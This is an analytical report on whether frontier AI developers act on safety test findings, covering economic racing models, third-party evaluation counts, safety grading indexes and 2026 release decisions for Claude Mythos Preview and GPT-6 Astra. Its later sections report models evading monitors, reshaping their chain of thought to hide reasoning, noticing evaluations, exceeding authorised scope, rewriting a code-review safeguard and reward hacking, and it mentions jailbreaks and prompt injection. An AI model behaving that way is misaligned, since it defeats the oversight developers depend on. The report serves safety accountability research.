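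Other economists are more hopeful about restraint. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two companies that watch each other and can change speed at any time. A disaster would permanently end both companies' profits. When the risk is low, both race. At intermediate levels, either racing or restraint can last, and at high levels only restraint does. The companies slow down purely to protect their own future earnings. Restraint is harder to sustain if each can hide its most capable systems until launch.

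Information about rivals therefore helps in this model but hurts in the one by Armstrong and colleagues, because Armstrong's teams choose once and cannot respond to one another. Speed of response also matters in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), where companies that learn too slowly that a rival has stopped may both keep going until disaster strikes. Prompt, credible news of a rival's pause could make it easier for a developer to act on its own bad test results, although the developer may also be tempted to wait for its rival to stop first.

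The size of the reward for being first is also in dispute. Choi and colleagues point out that early users generate data that improve a product, and that customers find it costly to switch once they have built a system into their work. Two contributors to Lawfare argue that rivals quickly copy AI advances and that AI products show few of the network effects that would protect an early leader. If so, B is smaller than executives believe, which gives them less reason to override a warning.

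But beliefs may be enough to start a race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports on a game in which pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind. Each unsafe choice added to that player's own risk, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, so a low s cannot explain why players who were behind chose it more often. This finding came from exploratory analysis, though, and volunteers in a game have far less at stake than executives.

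### Results that change before they reach the decision-maker

So far the decision-maker has received every test result unaltered. In a company, analysts write up the results, and the people who want to launch may control the analysts' pay and promotion. Suppose that nervous analysts report only half of their positive results. Executives then hear about only 40% of dangerous models, although the test catches 80%. A clean report now leaves a 3.2% chance of harm, but executives who don't know about the missing reports think the chance is 1.2%, as it would be if the analysts had reported everything.

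Analysts can also mislead executives without deliberately hiding a failed test, because they choose how many attempts to give a model, which tools to let it use and which version to examine. If they run three independent versions of the test and show executives only the most favourable result, 49% of dangerous models will pass, even if each test is sound. The chance of harm after a clean report is then 2.5%.

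Executives may prefer not to ask for more testing. A company with a high cut-off for blocking a release will release the model whatever the test finds, so the result is of little use to it except in choosing safeguards. A written warning might also become evidence in a later lawsuit.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a different explanation, the normalisation of deviance, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of NASA and the 1986 space shuttle disaster. Engineers notice something outside the expected range, investigate it and write a technical argument that the risk is acceptable. When the next flight goes well, they come to regard the anomaly as normal and judge the next anomaly against this wider range. Over several rounds they accept a condition they would have rejected at the start, though nobody believes they have broken a rule.

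On Vaughan's account, better incentives would not have been enough at NASA, because the managers who made the decision no longer saw an unusual danger to weigh against the delay. She rejected the idea that they had knowingly risked lives to keep to their schedule.

A team that drops its concern about a serious fault after three uneventful releases has inferred far too much from them. Suppose a test result implies a 30% chance that the fault exists, and the fault would cause visible harm in one release out of ten. One uneventful release should lower the estimate only to about 28%, and three should lower it to about 24%.

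An AI developer could follow the same path. Its testers might first delay a launch because a model tried to get around the limits on its access, then accept a milder version of the behaviour in the next model, and by the fifth model describe it in a standard paragraph of the system card. Vaughan's theory may fit AI less well than spaceflight, because each new model differs from the last and the same anomaly may not recur. But frequent releases give staff many chances to get used to a warning.

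### What could raise the company's share of the harm

Companies have weaker incentives to invest in safety when harm is widespread, delayed or hard to trace to its source, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Its example is AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent. Much of the harm falls on the victims, who may never have been customers of the company.

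Defenders of market incentives can answer that a company has reasons to care about harm to others: courts can award damages, customers can leave, and researchers can resign if executives ignore their findings. These pressures can change a release decision even if the company doesn't bear the whole cost of the harm. In the worked example, the company stops the release after a positive result if it expects to bear at least about $1.7 billion of the $10 billion in harm.

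Pressure from customers has some theoretical support. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models an AI developer that sells access to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use its chatbot to answer customers. An agency loses money when its chatbot gives bad legal advice. Safety training reduces these losses and helps the agency win sales from its rivals, so the agencies spend more on safety than would be best for the industry's total profits. The developer may spend too little, because it captures only part of the benefit. The model covers common errors and excludes catastrophic risks.

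A company doesn't need to bear all the harm for its incentives to match society's. Choi and colleagues showed that the right share also depends on how much customers gain from a safe product after paying for it. If that gain equals the company's profit, the company should be liable for half the harm, and full liability would make it too cautious.

The case for market pressure is much weaker for the disasters that safety frameworks are mainly meant to prevent, because a company can lose no more than it is worth. A large developer might survive a $10 billion judgment, but it could pay only a fraction of a loss in the trillions. Courts may also struggle to trace a biological attack to advice from one model. Liability and reputation should therefore give test results the most influence where accidents are common, visible and easy to attribute.

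### Observations that would separate the explanations

A company may release a model after a safety test finds a problem because it would bear too little of the harm or because it fears losing to a rival. Its executives may also never have seen the result, or may have grown used to results like it. Outsiders can't tell which explanation applies from the launch alone, but other evidence could help distinguish them.

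A company might release a model despite a worrying safety finding because it bears too little of the harm. If so, it would probably make cheap fixes but refuse expensive delays, and a stricter liability law would probably make it more cautious even if its tests stayed the same. If competition is the cause, its response would probably depend on when its rivals plan to launch. It might wait a month over a finding when it is well ahead, but release despite a similar one when a rival is about to launch.

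Problems with reporting would show up in successive drafts. Investigators could compare the raw results with the summary that executives read to see whether the summary described the findings more mildly. They could also check whether outside testers with the same access found more problems than employees did.

Evidence of normalisation would appear over a longer period. A developer would probably argue in detail about an anomaly when it first appears and give it only a routine sentence when it recurs, even when no rival is close. Looser rules alone would not prove normalisation. Anthropic extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six after finishing one round late, which could reflect either a slipping standard or a sensible correction.

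Costly delays are the best evidence that market pressure works. Suppose a company gives up $0.5 billion by delaying a release after a test indicates a 30% chance of a $10 billion harm, and its records show that it delayed because of the result. The expected harm is $3 billion, so if the company was acting only on its financial interests, it must have expected to bear at least about 17% of the harm.

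## Studies that count how developers respond to outside findings

The internal records that would show why a company delayed a release rarely become public, but researchers can count how often developers publicly act on problems that outsiders have found. Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler published such a count in November 2026, in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, from the Belfer Center at Harvard's Kennedy School. They found an adequate public response to about one in seven serious findings.

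Other groups grade developers' safety practices more broadly. Some grade the promises in companies' published policies, and others look at what the companies and their models do.

### The Belfer Center's count

The researchers reviewed 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models, and the researchers classified 211 of them as adverse. An adverse finding had to be empirical, concern an identifiable model or developer, and describe something that could be a credible safety hazard under developers' own public safety frameworks. This standard is fair because developers can't easily object that the researchers invented the danger.

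The researchers looked for a response from the company to each of 179 findings that met criteria for significant risk they had set in advance. They counted only a specific and proportionate measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document the measure publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding.

Suppose a university team shows that a chatbot will write attacks on water-treatment pumps, and the developer adds a filter that blocks them. The filter counts as a response if the developer describes it in its release notes and credits the team, but not if the notes mention only "improved cyber safeguards". It would also not be enough for the team's own report to say that the developer had fixed the problem, because the documentation must come from the company.

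By this definition, 154 of the 179 findings (86.0%) had no adequate response. The researchers counted policy responses separately and found them for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%). Only one of the 40 involved binding action.

The Belfer Center study's abstract does not break these totals down by developer or type of evaluator, and it does not identify the binding case. A few developers that never respond could produce the same 86% as a whole industry that responds occasionally. The abstract also does not report how often the people who classified the responses agreed, which matters because two careful readers could disagree about whether a partial fix is "proportionate" to a risk.

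The researchers found limited public evidence that developers consistently respond to outside findings in a way that others can attribute and verify. Their figures do not show that developers ignored 86% of serious warnings. They recommend formal rules on response and follow-up, modelled on those in industries such as food and finance.

### Fixes that the public cannot see

Before a release, testing often alternates with fixes, as Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute explained in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). A company may therefore fix a problem before the evaluator publishes anything. The problem may then never appear in a public report, or may appear without a statement from the company about what it changed.

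Nobody knows how many of the 154 findings led to private fixes. The table below is an illustration, not an estimate. It assumes every private fix was specific and proportionate and all 25 public responses were genuine.

| Share of the 154 findings fixed privately | Findings still without a fix | Share of all 179 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 154 | 86% |
| A quarter | About 116 | 65% |
| Half | 77 | 43% |

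Most of the serious findings led to a fix only if developers privately fixed at least 65 of the 154 problems, or 42%. That would be a lot of unannounced work, but it is not implausible for companies that continuously test and patch their models. The public record therefore supports a minimum response rate of 14% but provides little evidence about the maximum.

These studies can also overstate how often developers act on outside findings, because a company might credit an outside team for a change it had already planned or announce a fix that does not work. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards before launch, but UK AISI could not run the tests needed to verify the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). These errors can change the result much less than private fixes can, because only 25 findings had an adequate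 public response. If five of those responses had failed, the share without a working fix would rise by about three percentage points.

A response is also not always uptake, since a small patch may leave a model on sale on the same terms.

Some findings may not deserve a response. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make sure results apply outside the specific settings of a test. OpenAI called independent evaluations critical to safety in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), but it also set out conditions for a valid one and pointed out that many earlier evaluations had treated models like chatbots. A developer that thinks a test was badly designed could reasonably leave its model unchanged, though publishing its reasons would help outsiders.

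### Which findings reach the public

The 1,120 findings are also a selective sample of what outside testers have learned. Developers hold the data, logs and model access that evaluators need. They can therefore largely determine what outsiders test, who does the testing and what becomes public, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, add that readers can rarely tell from public information whether a negative result was softened or withheld. Casper is one of the many co-authors of that paper, which argues for much more outside auditing, so he came to the Belfer Center study with a known position on the subject.

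It is unclear whether this selection makes the 86% too high or too low. Developers may suppress the most embarrassing findings, in which case the true response rate could be lower. But a tester who works closely with a company may report a flaw privately and see it fixed, while an academic with no such relationship publishes a paper months after the model's release. The published sample would then contain too many findings that developers had little reason or opportunity to act on.

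Outside testing also makes up a minority of evaluations. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* covers 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and classifies 68% of them as internal, leaving about 166 from outside. The same outside evaluators recur across developers, and some receive money from developers whose models they help test. The Belfer Center's count does not measure how executives respond to their own staff, who produce most of the evidence before a launch.

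Auditors with access to internal records could settle some of these questions by dating a fix and checking whether an outside finding prompted it. Most outside evaluators have not had access to developers' live internal systems, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported in early December 2026 that the White House's SI Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. It is not yet clear whether these audits will cover responses to individual findings.

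### Grades for published policies

SaferAI, a French nonprofit that studies risk management, grades developers' safety frameworks. Its July 2025 ratings used 65 criteria, such as whether a company tests with third parties and whether it discloses how often it evaluates its models, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). A company scored 0% on any criterion its framework did not mention. Google DeepMind had scored twice as high as Meta in October 2024, but Meta overtook it in the July 2025 ratings. SaferAI last updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

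Google DeepMind replied that the 2025 report did not account for all of its safety efforts. The objection is reasonable, because a company that does careful work but promises little will score badly when it is rated on its promises. SaferAI's chief executive, Siméon Campos, told Semafor that many companies had taken a big step by writing down their plans, but the plans still fell well short of what experts consider adequate.

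One criterion in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* was whether a company commits to sharing test results with those who should see them. Anthropic scored 90% because it promised to inform the public, government bodies, its staff, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. This criterion counted for 85% of the score for transparency of results, which came to 77%. Since 85% of 90 is 76.5, Anthropic must have earned almost nothing on the remaining 15%. It scored 50% on whether third parties replicate its tests, because it promised to release materials and consult experts but did not require replication. Anthropic could have raised that score by adding a replication requirement to its policy, even if no one had repeated a test.

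Sixteen companies pledged at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit to adopt policies for evaluating severe risks by 10 February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that ten of them had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge. It gave Anthropic the highest grade, a B-, and gave six companies an F. This tested the companies' conduct only in a narrow sense, since much of the pledge was to write a policy. By mid-2026 Meta and xAI, both among the ten, had published frameworks, while Mistral still had none.

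Grading policy documents is most useful for tracking changes to companies' promises. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Readers can check this without access to the companies by comparing successive versions of each policy.

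### Grades for conduct

The Future of Life Institute's index, published in July 2026, covers companies' documents and conduct. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 on a scale where an A is 4.0) and Mistral came last with an F (0.33).

Three of the six areas help separate what companies promise from what they do. The safety frameworks grade is based on published policies, while the risk assessment grade covers the testing that companies have carried out. The current harms grade covers models' performance on safety benchmarks, companies' handling of serious incidents, and military use.

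| Company | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | C- | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | D- | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- |
| xAI | D | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The three leading companies do similarly well in all three columns, but the grades of lower-ranked companies diverge. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no published framework, yet both did better on current harms than Meta, which has one. Nine companies are too few to establish a pattern, but predicting the current harms grades from the framework grades would have put Meta ahead of both Chinese companies.

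None of the index's six indicators for risk assessment measures whether a company acted on a bad result. The closest measure elsewhere in the index is an indicator, added in this edition, of how companies respond to serious incidents. Reviewers credited Alibaba Cloud with properly addressing a case in which an AI agent acted without permission. But this indicator is based on publicly reported incidents, while a safety analysis is supposed to change a decision before anything goes wrong.

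The reviewers found that only OpenAI disclosed how its external tests related to internal deployment. It said that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use", so the completed results came too late to affect the decision to begin that use. At xAI, the reviewers found no procedure connecting a threshold breach to a deployment decision. A bad result might still stop a launch, but only if an executive chose to act on it.

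The index has serious limitations, most of which the Future of Life Institute acknowledges. The institute cannot verify what companies say, and it has trouble distinguishing a company that does little from one that discloses little. The grades rest largely on public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Only Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered the institute's survey. Reviewers could weigh the indicators within each area as they liked, so a change in grade may partly reflect a change in their judgement or in the panel. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, which is more a policy position than a safety practice.

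Mistral told AFP that the index's framework did not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral has less control over its models after release because their weights are open, which may explain why some safeguards do not fit its products. It does not explain why Mistral has no published safety framework, because a developer can test an open model before releasing it.

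Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, tests AI models rather than company policies. Its Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in December 2026, covers 17 benchmarks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One measures how often a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash did it 62.8% of the time. Another measures how often attackers can hijack a model by hiding instructions in material it processes. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against an open model from Nvidia.

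Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but it has ties to companies whose models it ranks. It developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, and its co-founder Zico Kolter was chairing the safety committee of OpenAI's board in April 2025.

A single round of such tests shows how models behave, but repeated rounds could also help show whether developers respond to criticism. If a weakness disappeared from a developer's next model soon after Gray Swan published it, that would suggest a response even if the developer had announced nothing. Repeated tests could therefore reveal some of the private fixes that the Belfer Center study could not count. The evidence would be imperfect, since a new model may improve for unrelated reasons, or its developer may have trained it to pass the published test without removing the underlying fault.

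## Release decisions in developers' own reports

Developers know about private fixes and delays that outside counts miss, and they describe some of them in system cards and public statements. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each explained publicly how their own tests had changed the release of a leading model. Each company kept using its model internally and gave some customers access, so the tests affected the timing and terms of access but did not prevent it entirely. The companies' accounts describe safeguards in detail but seldom give the launch plan that existed before the test results.

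### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic wrote in the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, published on 7 April 2026, that the model's "large increase in capabilities" had led it to decide against general release. Instead, a limited set of partners would use the model for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic would use the card's findings in releasing later models and designing their safeguards.

The concern was the model's skill at hacking. According to *Overview*, an online summary of the card, Mythos Preview solved every task in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and scored 0.83 on another benchmark, CyberGym. It also did better than earlier Claude models on almost every safety measure. For example, its rate of destructive actions was 0.8%, compared with 25% two generations earlier. Anthropic argued that the model's rare misconduct could still do more damage because the model is more capable.

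In *Claude Mythos* (2026), Mowshowitz argued that the restriction addressed a specific threat, since general release would have let anyone with a credit card attack unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. He contrasted this with OpenAI's 2019 delay of GPT-2, an early text generator, which was based only on a general worry about what the model might do. Mozilla's success in using Mythos to repair Firefox suggests that it could find such flaws.

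According to *Overview*, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction, so the company chose to act on the finding. That is encouraging, but it gives little assurance about later decisions, since executives could also choose to release a model despite a similar finding.

Publicity is another possible motive. Gizmodo raised the suspicion that AI companies talk up a model's dangers to advertise its power, and noted that OpenAI called GPT-2 too dangerous to release when three of Anthropic's future founders worked there. Anthropic may also have limited access to a small group of partners because it lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone. Neither motive rules out a real concern about hacking. But if Anthropic could not have served many more customers, it gave up little revenue by waiting, and the decision is weaker evidence that the company acted on the test results.

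Anthropic released two successors about two months later. It offered Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners and sold Claude Fable 5, which had extra safeguards, to paying customers, according to *Behold Mythos!*. By September, the restricted Mythos and the public Fable 5.1 were the same underlying model, but Mythos ran fewer safety classifiers (automatic filters), according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. Anthropic was therefore no longer withholding a whole model, only its less filtered version.

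### GPT-6 Astra

On the night of 6 August 2026 OpenAI concluded from several days of tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Its safety framework sets two conditions for this level, either of which is enough:

- The model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help.
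- The model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI announced the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company said it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and that it was monitoring all of the model's work as an agent, including in training. The interval between the finding and the decision was unusually short, and the decision concerned internal use, which many safety rules barely cover.

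On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level and said that its new safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model two days later, four weeks after the original finding.

The evidence for the Critical rating was strong. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal and supervised it for safety, but offered no ideas. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model took 29 hours to build a working attack on a widely used browser. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official version, which it did successfully after another 12 hours.

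Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws, up from 34 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI chose the rating that required more safeguards, although it could have cited the lack of a successful attack to argue for High, the lower rating.

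The restrictions on the release were substantial:

- A limited set of organisations got Astra first, with paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).
- Only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI planned to extend this to vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.
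- Customers whose accounts OpenAI considered risky got a version that refused more requests.
- Monitoring software read the model's reasoning and actions, and could stop a task that seemed to exceed what the user had asked for.

OpenAI tested whether Astra could write working demonstrations of attacks. Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks under the ordinary cyber safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue access. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that the safeguards could also interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security.

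OpenAI followed the procedure in its safety framework. The Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership then judged the safeguards sufficient. The system card summarizes the internal Safeguards Report that informed both the recommendation and the leadership's judgment. Outsiders would need to see the recommendation to learn whether the leaders overrode any of the group's advice.

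It is harder to say how long the finding delayed Astra, because none of OpenAI's posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September gives the launch date the company had in mind before the tests. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company said from the start that it would eventually release the model. It also suggests that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of cyber concerns.

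OpenAI also had its reputation to consider. In July, during a cyber evaluation, its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but another careless launch would have looked worse after the breach. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing for expected stock market listings. A listing could encourage either caution or a faster release, since investors may fear a disaster and also want a new product.

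### Training pauses and a shelved release

OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. In this stage of training, a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down: the Hugging Face breach and the evidence about Astra. It later said the two-week pause came after the breach and was meant to secure its training systems. The pause was therefore at least partly a response to an accident, which makes it weaker evidence that a safety test can stop work before anything has gone wrong. OpenAI also deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role in the breach, according to Fortune (2026).

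OpenAI used the time to isolate its training systems from the internet and extend its monitoring. Until then, it had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. Under the new rules, monitoring software is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false.

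This monitoring uses extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use to run. OpenAI also reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. These burdens make the stated reasons more believable, because a company that only wanted to look careful could have done so with less expense and delay. OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September.

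According to Axios, Anthropic insisted a few days before OpenAI's announcement that its own safety measures were strong enough that it did not need to slow down. On 31 August, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributed another pause at OpenAI to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. By 25 September, OpenAI had said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

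The clearest case of a test stopping a release came three days later. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said that OpenAI had dropped the public launch of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Gray Swan's tracker covered a GPT-6.2 Astra by December, so OpenAI had not abandoned the product line.

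| Decision | Finding | Time between them | Other possible motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview from general release (7 April) | Exceptional hacking skill | Six weeks from first internal use to publication | Publicity, limited computing capacity |
| OpenAI pauses some internal work on Astra (7 August) | Critical cyber level not ruled out (6 August) | Less than a day | Reputation after the Hugging Face breach |
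| OpenAI releases Astra with restrictions (3 September) | The same finding, confirmed by 1 September | Four weeks | Reputation, expected stock market listing |
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks (announced 18 August) | Hugging Face breach in July, then the Astra finding | Weeks, with no start date given | Reputation, protection of its own systems |
| OpenAI pauses training and tool use (by 25 September) | Agent evades a network filter (20 September) | Five days at most | Public criticism of earlier incidents |
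| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (reported 28 September) | Model does not reliably stay within its scope | Not public | Reputation, a successor already in development |

In these cases the companies mostly changed the terms or timing of their work, and they canceled only one planned launch, that of GPT-6.1 Astra. This fits the incentives of a company that bears only part of the harm from a launch. Such a company may limit a launch that it would never cancel.

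However, developers' reports probably make cancellations look rarer than they are, because companies normally publish a system card with a product. Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published a card without making it generally available, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a reference page on the model. The public learned about GPT-6.1 Astra from a newspaper. If a company drops a model before announcing it, outsiders may never learn of the decision.

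### Releases despite a worse finding

OpenAI released Astra even though one of its main safety results had worsened. Models like Astra write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and monitoring software checks it for signs of misconduct. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning revealed less than GPT-5.6 Sol's, mostly because it was shorter.

Astra could also control how it wrote out its reasoning. The testers gave it a problem and told it to write its reasoning in an odd way, such as in alternating capital and small letters. In passages of similar length, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. When the testers asked it a history question and told it to think about something else, it wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still gave the right answer. A model that can do this on request might be able to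 hide a harmful plan.

This ability had limits. Astra could not hide the reasoning needed for a hard problem inside innocent text. When OpenAI told Astra to secretly sabotage its systems in a test, a sensitive monitor that could see both Astra's reasoning and its actions caught almost every attempt. The monitoring system OpenAI actually uses did less well, and Astra sometimes avoided the top-priority alert that calls out the security team.

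OpenAI justified the release by pointing to better behaviour in other tests. In one, it gave the models extremely difficult hacking tasks and planted a shortcut they had no permission to use. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the shortcut in 55.4% of attempts and Astra never did. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 tasks its employees had given to earlier models. Its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

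Good behaviour in a test is less reassuring if the model knows it is being tested, and the best way to find out whether it knows is to read its reasoning. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. In 50.6% of samples at its highest reasoning setting, the model mentioned that it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that, because the model so often showed this awareness and the testing period was so short, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

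OpenAI built several of the tests after it had finished training Astra, so the model could not have practised on them. When OpenAI excluded the replayed tasks in which either model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than the other model. But a model that writes down less of its reasoning may notice a test without mentioning it, and this exclusion would not remove those cases.

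OpenAI wrote that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are aligned, but it gave no figure for the limit there. Readers therefore cannot tell how close Astra came to the limit, and OpenAI could later accept a further decline without visibly breaking this commitment.

Anthropic also released a model with a worse risk rating than its predecessor. It rated the alignment risk from Claude Opus 5 as "very low" and that from Claude Opus 5.5, launched in September, as "low". This does not necessarily mean that Anthropic ignored the finding, since a risk can grow and still be below the level at which a company would delay a release. But it shows that a worse result alone is not enough to hold back a model.

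### A British finding before the Astra launch

UK AISI gave Astra a new test based on recent cases in which models had attacked open-source software projects. Astra had to solve a difficult cybersecurity challenge in a simulated setting where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In some runs it tried to slip malicious code into an unrelated software project. It also invented identities and made useful contributions to win the developers' trust.

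Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they more clearly ruled it out. But customers have to write those clearer instructions themselves, and many will not think to forbid behavior they don't expect.

UK AISI interpreted these results cautiously because no real network was reachable, other AI models simulated the responses, and Astra often considered that the setting might be fake. The danger is much smaller if Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real. UK AISI was still running experiments to find out whether this was the case when OpenAI published the system card, so OpenAI launched the model before its outside tester had finished interpreting the results.

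OpenAI reported these findings at length, but its account of the tests lists no change made in response. The new monitoring of customers' use is meant to catch this type of behaviour, but OpenAI attributed it to its experience of using Astra internally. Under the Belfer Center's rules, the monitoring would therefore not count as a response to UK AISI.

OpenAI was more specific about problems that its own staff had found. Their automated searches found new jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) that got Astra to help develop attacks. OpenAI said it had added protections against these jailbreaks and was still testing them. Four private companies also looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. This kind of difference in detail may partly reflect timing, because a company can fix problems it finds itself without waiting for anyone's report or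 permission. If government testers' results arrive in the last days before a launch, the developer has little time to do more than publish them.

### Internal use

Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release but relied on it heavily in-house. *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, a post on the forum GreaterWrong, quotes a passage from the model's system card in which Anthropic said it had come to use the model "quite broadly", often with more freedom and less human involvement than it gave earlier models. Anthropic also described rare cases there in which the model took reckless measures to finish a difficult task, and wrote that earlier versions had sometimes seemed to hide what they had done.

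Different standards for internal use and external release can make sense when the danger comes from users, because an employee is much less likely than a stranger to ask the model to attack a bank. That argument fails when the danger comes from the model itself, which may have access to source code, passwords and other models inside the company. OpenAI made this distinction in its account of Astra, where it treated the risk of unauthorised actions by the model as applying to both internal development and external release.

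In one simulated replay, an employee asked for help with duplicate notifications, and Astra found a secret key in a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it rewrote a safeguard that allowed only reviewed code to go live. Serious flags were rare, at about one in 1,600 tasks, but a company running thousands of tasks a day would still see several.

OpenAI now requires a model like Astra to pass alignment tests before staff can use it, and then restricts its use for a period. It encrypts the model's files, monitors all of the model's tool use, and keeps people on call to stop it. OpenAI introduced these rules after the Hugging Face breach and the Astra finding, when it was already running Astra. Its account of internal deployment doesn't mention a leadership sign-off like the one for the public launch.

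The internal standard is stricter in one respect. People can stop any monitored Astra task inside the company, but the monitoring software cannot automatically pause some requests from outside developers, because those requests arrive separately and the system cannot link them into one conversation.

### Thresholds and reporting choices

The developer sets the threshold that a result must cross. OpenAI used four tests of whether Astra might have reached the Critical level for dangerous biological abilities, and the model fell short on all of them. Three of the tests were new, and OpenAI set their thresholds after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It called these thresholds preliminary and said it expected to change them.

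Most results were far from the threshold. On a test of predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, for example, the best score was 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. The exception was a test of predicting how well variants of a viral shell used in gene therapy would package genetic material, where Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. If OpenAI had set that threshold at 0.5, both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 0.529, would have exceeded it. That would not have settled the model's rating, but OpenAI would have had to explain the result.

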